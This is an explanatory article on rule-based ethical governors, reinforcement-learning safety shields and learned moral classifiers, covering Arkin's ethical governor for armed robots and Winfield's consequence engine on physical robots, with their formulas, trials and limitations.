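# Rule-based ethical governors and safety shields as precursors of learned artificial consciences

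## Checking an agent's action before it is carried out

An action check is a part of a robot or computer program that examines a proposed action and can block, replace or penalise it. Some checks compare the action with a norm, an explicit rule about what an agent must, may or must not do. Others use a moral classifier, a model trained on human judgements to score how wrong a described action is. Engineers have built action checks since 2009, first for simulated military robots and later for laboratory robots, programs that learn by trial and error, and agents that act through a language model. These checks draw on machine ethics, in which philosophers and roboticists study how a machine could keep within moral limits, and on formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs.

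### From proposal to intervention

Suppose a household robot's planning program proposes to open a bedroom drawer, take out a box of tablets and carry it to the woman in the kitchen. Before the arm moves, an action check has to establish what kind of action this is. Norms are written in terms of categories such as "medicine", "her own prescription" or "theft", but the camera supplies only pixels. Recognition is the step that turns sensor data or text into those categories. It can go wrong even when the norm is flawless, for instance if the box belongs to a visiting sister and its label faces the back of the drawer.

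The check next predicts what the action will lead to, because the harm may come later. Taking tablets out of a drawer hurts nobody, but harm comes half an hour later if the woman swallows a second dose. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading towards a cliff. The car has to slow down long before anything abnormal happens, so a check has to rule out every state from which the fall is unavoidable. Some designs skip prediction and judge the action by its description alone.

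Evaluation compares the action and its predicted outcome with a norm, such as "never bring a second dose within six hours", and gives a yes, a no or a numerical score. The intervention that follows may stop the robot's arm, substitute another action, such as calling the doctor, or let the robot go ahead and record a penalty.

*Robot Be Good*, a Scientific American article by the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, describes a real robot, a small humanoid that reminds a patient to take medicine, brings it, and e-mails an overseer when a refusal could do harm. Its program weighs the benefit of the medicine, the harm of going without it and the patient's autonomy. But the robot has to recognise very little of moral weight, because a human does this hardest stage in advance. The overseer, typically a physician, enters the greatest harm that a missed dose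 could cause and how long that harm would take to develop, and does the same for the benefit.

### Prohibitions, obligations and errors

A check that can only veto actions can enforce prohibitions, which rule out an action or outcome, but not obligations, which require one. If the robot never proposes to fetch the morning dose, the check has nothing to veto and the woman goes without it. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) notes that engineers commonly count "do nothing" as an action. A check that controls the whole list of options could therefore remove "wait" shortly before the dose is due, leaving only "fetch the tablets".

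Formal verification has a related distinction. A specification is a norm written in formal logic, precise enough for a program to decide whether a sequence of events satisfies it. A safety specification, in the words of Alshiekh and colleagues, states that "something bad should never happen", and every breach of it shows up after finitely many steps. "Give the dose before ten" is a safety specification, even though it is an obligation, because any breach is clear at ten o'clock. No finite record can prove that the robot has broken the rule "Give the dose eventually", so that rule is not a safety specification.

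A check can err by passing an action that breaks the norm (a missed violation) or by stopping an acceptable one (a false block). Krasowski and colleagues define a verified check so that it never accepts an unsafe action, provided that the model behind it covers everything relevant the real system can do. In exchange for this guarantee, the designer accepts that the check may block some safe actions.

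A moral classifier gives no such one-sided assurance. It scores each action, and the designer picks a threshold above which the check treats the action as wrong. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also stops more harmless actions. The choice is harder when violations are rare, because most of the actions stopped may be harmless. Suppose the robot proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 break a norm, and the check catches 90 per cent of the violations and wrongly stops 5 per cent of the other actions. It then stops 18 bad actions and 49 harmless ones, and 2 violations get through. An owner who meets nearly three needless refusals for each justified one may well switch the check off.

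Experimenters sometimes replace the classifier with an oracle, a source of correct labels, to find out how much harm comes from faulty recognition. Any violations that remain must have another cause.

### Agents that learn from reward

Several designs intervene in how an agent learns, so describing them requires some terms from reinforcement learning. In Barto and Sutton's textbook account, an agent senses the state of its environment, acts on it and has a goal. Its policy is the rule that maps each perceived situation to an action. At each step the environment sends the agent a single number, the reward. Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the long run. The agent isn't told which action is right and has to find out by trying. This creates the safety problem, because the agent may have to do something harmful before it receives any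 signal against doing it.

Reward concerns the immediate result, whereas value is the total reward the agent can expect from then on. A Q-value is the value of taking a particular action in a particular state. At breakfast time, with the drawer shut, the household robot might estimate a Q-value of 7 for "fetch the tablets" and 4 for "wait". Under a simple policy, it chooses the action with the higher number. Both numbers depend on what the designers chose to reward. If they rewarded only quick deliveries, a double dose delivered quickly would count as a success.

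### Where a check can sit

A check can run before the agent chooses, limiting it at every step to a list of permitted actions. Krasowski and colleagues call this action masking. If "fetch the tablets" is not on the list, the robot cannot choose it, even while it is still experimenting. But the check must evaluate every available action at every step, which takes time when there are many.

A check that sits after the choice has only one action to judge. It lets a safe proposal through and overrides an unsafe one. As Alshiekh and colleagues point out, this works even with an agent whose policy is already fixed and which has no information about the check. The override needs a substitute, and designers have several ways to supply it:

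- Replacement puts in a random permitted action or a prearranged failsafe.
- Projection finds the permitted action closest to the proposed one, which makes sense for steering angles but hardly for "fetch the tablets".
- With a ranking, the agent submits several actions in order of preference and the check takes the first that passes.

When a shield overrides an agent's proposed action during training, the designers can either punish the agent for the proposal or credit the proposal with the reward that the substitute action earned. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that under either rule the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

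Experiments have not settled whether it is better to check an action before or after the agent chooses it. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) reports that agents with a check before the choice outperformed agents with a check after it. Krasowski and colleagues tested an inverted pendulum and a quadrotor and found that replacing actions after the choice worked best on average across five learning algorithms. These are control problems without moral content, and the ranking probably depends on the task. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a known weakness of late overrides, which is that the system may oscillate at the edge of the safe region if the check intervenes only when the agent is about to leave it.

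Policy shaping puts the check inside the agent's values. It lowers an action's estimated value at the moment of choice and leaves the reward alone. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, use this formula:

$$Q'(c,a) = Q(c,a) - \gamma \cdot \mathbf{1}[f(a) > \tau]$$

Here Q is the original Q-value of action *a* in context *c*, *f* is the moral classifier's score and τ is the threshold. The term in bold equals 1 if the score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise, and γ is the size of the deduction, set at 10. If the classifier flags "fetch the tablets", the robot's estimate for that action drops from 7 to −3, so it chooses "wait", which has an estimate of 4. The deduction doesn't strictly ban an action, because if the classifier flags every option, they all lose 10 points and the agent does what it would have done anyway. The classifier also has limited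 information, because its input is a single sentence made of "I" and the action, such as "I take tablets", which doesn't show whose tablets they are.

A penalty in the reward works more slowly. The agent carries out the bad action, receives less reward and becomes less likely to repeat it. Krasowski and colleagues class such methods as soft constraints, which leave the agent free to explore every action and provide no formal guarantee. But the penalty can reflect what the action actually caused, an advantage that Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge.

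They also compared the two placements in 25 text adventure games. Their measure adds up the severity of an agent's immoral actions over an episode, with each action rated from 1 to 3. Without a check, the average was 3.13. When an oracle supplied correct labels, a reward penalty reduced the average to 1.26 and policy shaping reduced it to 0.13. With the moral classifier in place of the oracle, the figures were 2.15 and 1.90. Placement therefore made a much larger difference with correct labels than with those from a fallible classifier. The comparison used a fixed penalty of 0.5 for each immoral action, and a heavier penalty might have narrowed the gap.

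### Coded ethics, learned ethics and Moor's four kinds

Machine ethics classifies these designs by where their moral content comes from. A review of Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes top-down approaches as attempts to program ethical theories directly into robots. Bottom-up approaches rely on artificial evolution or machine learning, and hybrids combine the two. Allen, Wallach and Iva Smit had already discussed these strategies in *Artificial morality* (2005), where they stressed that each needs different criteria of success. One can judge a coded rule by whether it expresses the norm correctly, and a trained model by how often it agrees with human judgements on cases it was not trained on.

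Yale Scientific explains Wallach's view with the example of a robot caregiver whose patient refuses medication. When the robot can do only a few things, its designers can foresee the situations it will face and program a response to each. Once they can no longer predict those situations, they cannot program every response in advance. *A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* nevertheless argues for keeping explicit rules, because they let people predict what the machine will do and scrutinise how it reached a decision.

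The Andersons' medicine robot combines learning with hand-coding. A learning algorithm extracted a principle from cases in which humans had determined the correct decision, and the Andersons then encoded it in the robot's program. The principle is to challenge a patient's refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. An artificial conscience, meaning a moral classifier connected to an agent so that its scores change what the agent does, also combines the two approaches. It learns its standard of wrongness from examples, but designers set the threshold and the deduction by hand.

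A separate scheme, from the philosopher James Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, classifies machines by how much ethics they handle for themselves. The actions of ethical impact agents merely have ethical consequences, as when a digital watch gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have safety or security built into their design, like a cash machine that checks the balance and limits withdrawals. Explicit ethical agents process ethical information about varied situations and resolve conflicts between principles. Full ethical agents, such as normal adult humans, also have consciousness, intentionality and free will.

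The roboticist Alan Winfield applied Moor's scheme to his own work in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015). He argued that a robot that halts when a person steps in front of it is an implicit ethical agent, while his laboratory robot is an explicit one because it simulates the consequences of its possible actions and applies rules to choose between them. That reading is generous, since Moor's definition also requires reasonable resolutions when principles conflict, and Winfield concedes that hard-coded rules for minimising harm compel his robot's decisions and that it cannot justify them afterwards. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) also allows that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree. The scheme is still in use, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses its value for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

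### The designs and their evidence

Ronald Arkin's ethical governor of 2009 tests a robot's proposed lethal action against coded laws of war and rules of engagement, and suppresses the action if it fails. The consequence engine that Winfield and colleagues published in 2014 simulates the outcome of each available action and uses a safety rule to choose among them. Shields for reinforcement learners followed in 2017 and 2018. A program computes the shield from a specification and a simplified model of how the environment can change, and the shield removes or replaces actions that could lead to a violation. Hendrycks and colleagues introduced their learned artificial conscience in 2021. Developers now use both coded rules and trained classifiers to check language-model agents, in which a language model chooses actions such as sending a message or running code.

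These designs are hard to compare because they came with different kinds of evidence. A simulated demonstration shows that the norm can be coded and that the parts run together. If a programmer scripts five scenes at the drawer and the simulator supplies the label "medicine", the demonstration does not test recognition. An experiment with a physical robot adds noisy sensors and slipping wheels, and repeated runs show how behaviour varies under these conditions, though usually in a tidy laboratory.

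A proof covers more than any number of runs, because it holds for every sequence of events its model allows, including those nobody thought to test. The guarantee is limited to those sequences, so if the model contains no visitor who swaps the boxes, it does not extend to a house with visitors. Krasowski and colleagues add that provable methods do not apply at all where no faithful model of the safety-relevant dynamics exists.

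In controlled experiments, researchers train or run the same agent with and without a check, so they can attribute the difference to the check. Philosophical argument can show that no program could apply a particular norm as intended, but it cannot show how often this would cause problems. A benchmark, a fixed collection of test cases with agreed labels, measures the rates of missed violations and false blocks for those cases. A real home will have a different mix of cases and therefore a different number of needless refusals. Field reports show that people use a check and what happens when they do, but most have no comparison group.

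Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) argue in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* that the techniques available for verifying and validating robot assistants are too limited on their own. They combine model checking, an automated search through every state of a formal model, with simulation-based testing and experiments on a real robot.

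## Simulated demonstrations: the ethical governor for armed robots

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, built the ethical governor with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan in 2009, with funding from the US Army Research Office. He named it after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine running within set bounds. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (2012), by Arkin, Ulam and Alan Wagner, repeats the hypothesis behind the project, that autonomous systems could ultimately behave more humanely in war than human soldiers do. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment (ARO)*, from Arkin's Mobile Robot Lab, describes the goal as "an artificial conscience" for a robot. People wrote this conscience's rules by hand instead of training it on examples. They drew on the laws of war, such as the Geneva Conventions, and on rules of engagement, which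 tell a force when it may or must fire during a particular mission.

### The laws of war as data

The governor sits between the robot's controller, which proposes actions, and the motors and weapons that carry them out. It checks only proposed lethal actions. When one fails the check, the governor replaces it with a "null response", and in the prototype the robot then continues its mission without firing.

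Each norm takes the form of a constraint, a record with seven fields. They hold its type (prohibition or obligation), its origin, whether it is active on the present mission, a short description, a full description, a classification that fixes the order in which the program takes the constraints, and a logical form. The descriptions are there for people, so that an operator can read why the robot did or did not fire. What the program evaluates is the logical form, which for the prohibition on attacking cultural property reads:

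`TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark`

A target is "discriminated" once the robot has identified it with enough certainty. The formula describes the forbidden situation, so if it is true, the attack would break the rule.

The formula is stricter than the norm in two ways. The full description of the norm forbids attacks on cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art and science, but the formula rules out attacking any target near such a building. The formula also has no exceptions, although the law lets the protection lapse in some circumstances, for example when soldiers fight from inside the building. Both differences make the robot hold its fire more often, which would show up as false blocks.

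The governor keeps the laws of war in long-term memory, and changing them requires special two-key permission. It keeps rules of engagement in short-term memory because they change with each mission. In this scheme, the laws of war can only forbid actions, while rules of engagement can forbid an attack or require the robot to make one.

### The decision rule

A component called the evidence generator supplies the facts that the constraints apply to. It takes sensor data, the proposed action and mission information, such as the boundaries of the zones where the robot may attack, and turns them into logical assertions like "Target Within Killzone". It posts these on the evidence blackboard, a shared memory that the rest of the governor reads. The generator recomputes the assertions every time the controller proposes an action, so they describe the current scene.

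A second component fetches the active constraints from memory and passes them to the constraint interpreter, a small logic program. The interpreter fills in each constraint's logical form with the assertions on the blackboard and determines which are true. It does this only if someone has authorised lethal force, military necessity exists, a human has assumed responsibility and the target is sufficiently discriminated. To meet the last condition, the robot's perception system must assign each label, such as "combatant", a degree of certainty above a threshold set before the mission.

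The interpreter then applies this rule to a proposed attack *a*:

$$\text{permit}(a) \iff \big(\forall c \in C_{\text{forbidden}}:\ c(a)=\text{false}\big)\ \wedge\ \big(\exists c \in C_{\text{obligate}}:\ c(a)=\text{true}\big)$$

The governor can permit lethal force only if every active prohibition evaluates to false and at least one active obligation evaluates to true. If either condition fails, the interpreter sends a suppression message to the lethality permitter, the gateway between the controller and the weapons. It also reports to the robot's planning system which constraints caused the suppression, so that the robot or a human commander can choose another course. If a target has surrendered or is wounded, a separate branch of the algorithm has the robot notify friendly forces to take a prisoner.

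The second condition distinguishes the governor from checks that allow whatever no rule forbids. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (2009), Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argue that a robot should kill only when its rules of engagement require it, not whenever they permit it. Because the governor can only veto actions, this obligation further restricts when the robot may fire and cannot make it attack.

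When evidence is missing, the rule errs toward restraint only if the robot has overlooked a reason to shoot. If it fails to notice that the vehicles ahead are an enemy convoy, no obligation holds and it does not fire. But if it fails to notice a cemetery, the prohibition evaluates to false and nothing in the logic stops the attack. Trained classifiers depend on recognition in the same way.

An attack that passes both tests must still be proportionate. The collateral damage estimator searches the available ways to carry it out, rejects any that would break a prohibition, and looks for the one with the least expected harm to civilians and buildings. Arkin's team based this step on the political theorist Michael Walzer's principle of double intention. The older principle of double effect excuses civilian deaths that an attacker foresees but does not intend, if they are not disproportionate.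 Walzer adds that the attacker must try to reduce them.

The estimator compares the remaining harm with a limit that depends on the target's military necessity, which a table ranks from 1 to 5. At level 1, the robot may fire only if it predicts no collateral damage. The limit is low damage at level 2, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and high damage at level 5. If even the least harmful option exceeds the limit, the governor suppresses the attack.

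Arkin's team stated that the values in this table were hypothetical. Somebody would have to supply real ones before a robot like this could operate, and much of the moral judgement would lie in choosing them. For example, the table sets no ceiling at the top level, where only the prohibitions still protect civilians.

### Two missions in simulation

Arkin's team tested the prototype in MissionLab, their laboratory's simulation software for autonomous robots. They had a simulated unmanned aircraft fly a set route with permission to attack enemy soldiers and vehicles inside two zones. They set the controller to propose an attack on every enemy it identified, which gave the governor attacks to block. Military necessity was at level 2 of 5.

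In the first scenario, the aircraft finds a muster, or gathering, of enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, and the controller proposes an attack. The evidence generator classifies the target as discriminated, within the permitted zone, a muster, and near a cultural landmark. The last classification triggers the cultural-property prohibition, because the programmers had classed cemeteries as landmarks. The governor suppresses the attack and reports which prohibition applied.

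The second scenario puts an enemy convoy between a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition initially rules out the attack, and the obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged" holds, so the governor runs the damage estimator. The estimator rejects an option that would damage the hospital, because a prohibition protects hospitals absolutely. No such prohibition covers the apartment building, but damaging it would cause more harm than the target's importance allows. The estimator finds an option that spares both buildings, and the governor permits the attack even though it may kill the people in the taxi. No available option would eliminate the risk to civilians. Since the table tolerates only low damage at level 2, the prototype must have counted a possible civilian death as low damage.

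In both runs the governor followed its rules, using facts that the simulation supplied. The runs involved no real sensors and therefore no sensor errors, so they did not measure how often the governor would miss violations or wrongly block attacks. Arkin's team called accurate target discrimination a major assumption of the research. Three years later, Arkin and colleagues wrote that such discrimination was beyond the state of the art in most situations, though they expected machines to surpass people at it eventually through faster processing, a wider range of sensors and data shared across a network.

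The logic also discards information about uncertainty. Suppose the threshold for identifying a combatant is 95 per cent and the robot's confidence estimates are accurate. Of every twenty people it accepts as combatants at exactly that level, on average one is not. But the logic treats "Target Is Discriminated" as true once confidence reaches the threshold, so the constraints apply to all twenty in the same way.

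The demonstrations also had no comparison condition. A run without the governor would have been uninformative, since the controller would have fired on the funeral. Testing whether robots can behave more humanely than soldiers would require presenting human soldiers with the same scenes. Arkin and colleagues took the cemetery scenario from an Associated Press report of September 2006, according to which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. That case does not favour the robot, because the people in charge held their fire without a governor.

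### Guilt and responsibility

The governor acts on forecasts of harm, which can be wrong, so Arkin's laboratory added an ethical adaptor that restricts the robot after an attack does more damage than expected. The adaptor keeps a running value called guilt, though Arkin and colleagues stress that this is only a variable and that the robot feels nothing.

After each attack the adaptor compares the observed damage with the estimate that the governor made beforehand. If the difference exceeds a set tolerance, guilt rises by an amount that the laboratory adapted from a psychological model of when people feel guilty:

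$$\text{Guilt} = a\,(\beta-\theta), \qquad \beta=\sum_k \sigma_k\beta_k+\tau$$

Here β_k is the amount of each kind of harm, σ_k is its weight, τ reflects input from the human operator, θ is a threshold set for the robot, and *a* reduces the result when the mission is important. Guilt can only rise during a mission, unless an operator overrides the adaptor. As guilt passes successive thresholds, the robot loses its weapons, the most destructive first. At the maximum, which was 100 in the demonstration, it loses all of them until a review, though it can still do reconnaissance.

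In the simulated example, a first attack kills two civilians and badly damages a building, when the robot had predicted neither. The mission has medium importance, so *a* is 0.75, and the operator's input and the threshold do not enter the sum:

$$0.75\,\big[(2\times 1)+(1\times 50)+(1\times 25)\big]=57.75$$

The robot loses its most destructive class of weapons. After a second attack causes more unexpected casualties, guilt reaches the maximum and the robot is disarmed.

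The two deaths themselves contribute 1.5 points. Civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance allowed add 37.5 points, and excess damage to buildings adds 18.75. Harm within the allowance therefore adds very little to the variable. A friendly casualty has infinite weight and would disarm the robot at once. On a mission of high importance, *a* falls to 0.5, and the same attack would add only 38.5 points. Arkin and colleagues describe all these numbers as arbitrary placeholders in a proof of concept. They also planned a review after each mission that could add new prohibitions to the governor, but had not implemented it.

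The philosopher Robert Sparrow had argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime committed by a fully autonomous weapon. Arkin and colleagues reply that a program, the responsibility advisor, can make the people who send the robot out accept responsibility explicitly before the mission starts. It first checks that the user is authorised and has up-to-date training. The user then selects a mission, reads and accepts each obligation in plain language, does the same for any prohibition that has changed since the training, and types their name to take final responsibility.

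The advisor also handles overrides. A single operator can immediately stop the robot from firing. Making it fire against the governor's decision takes two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, and the system sends a record of the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues recommend against using overrides that make the robot fire, and suggest that designers might do well to leave them out so that the system can err only on the side of not firing.

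They implemented only part of the advisor. In their feasibility test, an experimenter played a naive user on two missions, including the cemetery scenario, and the advisor displayed the relevant obligations and prohibitions. The test showed that the screens worked. They left it to later experiments to determine whether people who use the advisor obey the laws of war more closely than people who do not.

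Arkin and colleagues firmly advised against using machine learning in any ethical part of the architecture if it stores what it learns as numbers rather than readable rules. An operator can inspect an explicit list of constraints, and correct it if necessary, before accepting responsibility for a mission. Any changes from the adaptor's review would have to be readable constraints and wait until the mission was over.

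### A governor for patients and caregivers

Arkin told Robohub that the architecture was meant above all to be general rather than fitted to one set of circumstances, and cited a version for health care. Shim and Arkin, in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (2015), designed that version for people with early-stage Parkinson's disease. Many of them lose control of their facial muscles, and caregivers may misread the resulting blank expression. A companion robot would sit with the patient and caregiver and step in when someone's dignity was under threat.

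The new governor keeps the evidence generator and the blackboard from the military version. The military version checks what the robot proposes to do, whereas the new one monitors two humans and decides whether the robot should intervene, so it hardly checks actions at all. Shim and Arkin replaced the constraints with if-then rules because the robot now needs a choice of responses as well as a veto.

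Shim and Arkin drew six rules from clinical manuals. Four prohibit the patient from yelling, using foul language, interrupting or being too quiet, and the other two require that the patient stay until the end of the session and that everyone remain safe. To detect yelling, the robot measures the average loudness of the patient's voice in the first few minutes. If the voice later stays a set amount above that level for long enough, the robot turns its head to the patient and says something like "Let's calm down now." If several rules apply at once, safety comes first, and the robot does not repeat a response that has already failed.

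One specialist in occupational therapy reviewed the rules and asked for safety to have priority, for more use of each patient's medical history, and for responses that do not blame the patient. The last request relates to a problem with the rules, because five of the six concern only the patient's behaviour, although the misunderstanding that the robot is supposed to repair often starts with the caregiver.

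*Intervening Ethical Governor*, a web page about work that Shim, Arkin and Michael Pettinati published in 2017, describes a follow-up user study in which they put the system on a humanoid robot and recorded simulated interventions. They showed the videos to people aged 60 or older and asked in interviews whether the robot's responses were appropriate. Such interviews can show whether an intervention looks acceptable to an onlooker, but not whether it helps a patient and a caregiver in the middle of a difficult conversation.

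*A Robot to Provide Support in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (Pettinati and Arkin, 2018) then proposed a model that covers both the patient and the caregiver. Its list of troubled states includes a caregiver who is inattentive, aggressive or unresponsive to the patient's distress. Pettinati and Arkin were still setting up the study to validate the model, in which a program would first have to recognise these states as well as human observers do, and an autonomous robot would then have to intervene. Arkin's later research took up a different limitation of the governor, which applies a single code of conduct. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Jason Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) describes a three-year project on how robots could reconcile the different answers that ethical frameworks give.

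### Adoption and official policy

No armed force has publicly reported using the governor. This is weak evidence that none has borrowed from it, because military programmes are often secret, but the published design was far from a usable product. Arkin and colleagues wrote that their research was a proof of concept and that its constraints would not necessarily capture everything needed on a battlefield. Some philosophers object that no such component could be a moral judge, however complete its rules.

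Official policy has focused on human control. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, but it does not require a component like the governor. No treaty devoted to autonomous weapons is in force. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General called on states to conclude a binding one by 2026. A group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is due to report to that convention's review conference in November 2026.

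## Experiments with physical robots: the consequence engine

Arkin's military governor ran only in simulation and could do no more than restrain a robot. A group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory and Humboldt University in Berlin put an action check on physical robots and designed it to make a robot intervene when someone else was in danger. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, call it a consequence engine because it estimates the consequences of each action before the robot takes it.

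The consequence engine is a robot simulator that runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller. It contains a copy of the controller and models of the robot, its surroundings and anyone nearby. Each cycle, the engine starts from the current positions and headings of everyone in the scene and simulates the next few seconds for each of the robot's possible next actions in turn. An evaluator scores the outcomes for danger, and a logic layer applies safety and ethical rules to the scores. The controller receives the weighted actions only after the engine has gone through every action. Without the engine, the robot would still drive around and pursue its goal, but it would not predict the results of its actions.

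The robot's possible actions include standing still, so the engine also predicts what will happen if the robot does nothing, and it can rate another action higher. This lets it enforce an obligation to help, which a veto alone cannot do.

### Why the robot chooses to collide

In Winfield and colleagues' example, a robot and a woman are both heading for a deep hole. The robot has four possible actions. The evaluator rates danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal) and gives a low-speed collision a 4.

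| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Only the woman falls in |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | A slow bump, and neither falls in |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Only the woman falls in |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action with the least dangerous outcome for the human. Here the woman's scores are 10, 10, 4 and 10. They differ, so the robot chooses the action with the lowest score, 4, and goes ahead right. It gives up two actions that would have left it unharmed and bumps into the woman before she reaches the hole. If she were too far away to reach, all four of her scores would be 10, and the robot would turn left or stand still.

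The robot's own score counts only when the human's scores are tied. The robot would drive into the hole even to reduce the human's score from 4 to 3, if that were the only way to do so. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, also describes "ahead right" as the action with the lowest combined score, and the sums are 10, 20, 8 and 10. But adding the scores is a different rule. If the robot's score for the collision were 7 instead of 4, the sum for "ahead right" would be 11 and standing still would win, whereas the two-branch rule would still choose the collision.

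Winfield and colleagues note that their rule closely resembles the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. They do not claim that an ethicist would accept the robot as ethical.

### Trials with e-puck robots

The team tested the engine on an e-puck, a small two-wheeled research robot, in a 220 by 180 centimetre arena with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. A second e-puck stood in for the human. It drove straight ahead, used infrared sensors to avoid obstacles and had no information about the hole.

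The engine ran every half-second. Its simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds of events in each cycle. This was enough to test about 30 actions, looking 10 seconds ahead for each. The team defined each action as driving to one point on a six-by-five grid around the hole and the robot's goal.

To score that many actions, the team used potential functions, which give every point in the arena a number so that the robot moves as if pulled. One function pulled the robot towards its goal. A stronger one, active only when the simulation showed another robot in danger, pulled it towards that robot. The sum at each grid point became the action's basic value, and a further step accounted for the estimated danger to all the robots. The trials therefore tested a weighted sum rather than the printed two-branch rule, which puts the human first whatever the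 scores. The sum does this only if the designers make the second pull strong enough.

When the robot was alone, it avoided the hole in every run, although the hole lay on the straight line to its goal. When the second e-puck headed for the hole, the robot left its route and drove into the other's path. The second e-puck's obstacle avoidance turned it away from the hole, and the robot went on to its goal. This rescue also succeeded every time, but Winfield and colleagues do not report the number of runs for either trial. Ten successes in ten runs, for example, would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

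The trials tested movement and timing far more than perception. The robot never had to recognise a hole or a human, because the team told it where the hole was and an overhead tracking system supplied both robots' positions. A laptop ran the engine and sent the results over WiFi. The world model was fixed in advance, so the robot could not respond to any change in its surroundings. The other robot, which stood in for the human, was programmed to cooperate by swerving. A real person looking at her phone might walk into the robot, or step round it and carry on towards the hole.

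In *Machine Ethics*, Winfield, Michael and colleagues treat recognizing risks to people as an open problem. A care robot would have to perceive whether someone is at risk and what the risk is, and both depend on things like whether the person is frail or a nurse is already in the room.

Blum, Winfield and Verena Hafner later used the engine for the robot's own safety and compared robots with and without it. According to Robohub's *Simulation-based internal models for safer robots*, the robot without the engine had another robot inside its safety radius for about 20 per cent of the run on average. With the engine, the average fell to zero, though the robot took slightly longer and drove slightly further. The engine ran 8 to 10 simulations per time step.

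### Two humans and a robot that dithers

For a third trial, the team added another e-puck as a second "human". Both "humans" started at the same distance from the hole and drove towards it. In 33 runs, the robot rescued one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, according to Winfield's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (Robohub, 2014). The original paper reports matching rates of about 58 per cent for at least one rescue and 9 per cent for two, and the Australian engineering magazine Create Digital also gives 14 failures. With so few runs, the true rate of at least one rescue could plausibly be between about 41 and 73 per cent.

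The 14 failures puzzled the team because the robot had enough time to save one of the two. In the videos, it started towards one, turned almost at once towards the other, and reached neither, which Winfield calls dithering.

The engine recalculates all the consequences every half-second and keeps no record of what it chose before. When two people are equally close to the hole, a small change in position can reverse the comparison and make the robot turn round. Half a second later the comparison may reverse again. Each turn uses up time, until neither rescue is possible.

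Most of the successes came from chance. The robots never started in exactly the same positions or at exactly the same time, so in some runs the engine detected danger to one "human" before the other, and the robot was already on its way. The 58 per cent success rate therefore reflects the uneven starts more than the robot's ability to decide.

Starting fresh every half-second also made the single rescue reliable, which complicates the obvious fix of giving the engine a memory. The engine predicts that the other robot will keep going in a straight line, which it did only roughly. Each new cycle corrected the error, which shrank as the other robot came closer.

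The team chose not to program a rule for deciding whom to save, because it thought such a rule should rest on "ethical rather than engineering grounds". That is reasonable, but dithering is a different problem. A robot that tossed a coin and kept to the result would probably have saved somebody in most runs, and few ethicists would prefer a robot that saves nobody. In their robotics workshop slides, *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015) considered making the robot remember its first decision and stick to it, but they dismissed the idea as "just as bad" and reported no test of it. Their objection has some force, since the person the robot chose first might turn away from the hole unaided while the other kept walking toward it.

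Indecision can also arise when nobody needs rescuing. In *The pedestrian experiment*, Winfield describes two simulated robots that try to pass each other, like pedestrians who keep stepping to the same side. In one trial the impasse lasted until each robot's fifth turn.

### The ethical layer on humanoid robots

Dieter Vanderelst, then at the Bristol laboratory, rebuilt the design with Winfield for the Nao, a humanoid robot 60 centimetres tall. In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) call the new version an ethical layer, which sits on top of an existing controller and checks its options before the robot acts. They argue that a separate layer can act as a fail-safe and that engineers can examine it without examining the rest of the robot. A separate layer also suits formal verification, which Winfield and two computer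 scientists had already tried on a consequence engine in a small grid world.

A second Nao played the human. The arena had two tables as possible destinations, one of which the experimenters designated as dangerous. The robot took the table closest to the other's line of gaze as its destination. It then compared up to five options, namely going to either table or to one of three points on the other's predicted path. For each option it simulated where both robots would end up and calculated a safety score for each of them:

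$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(d-0.25)}}$$

Here *d* is the distance in metres between the robot's final position and the dangerous table. The score is 0.08 at the table itself, 0.5 at 25 centimetres and 0.92 at half a metre. If the human's score is 0.75 or less, meaning the human would end up within about 36 centimetres of the danger, only that score counts. Above 0.75, the layer evaluates the robot's own safety and whether the option obeys the human's order. This reproduces Asimov's ranking of human safety first, then obedience, then self-preservation.

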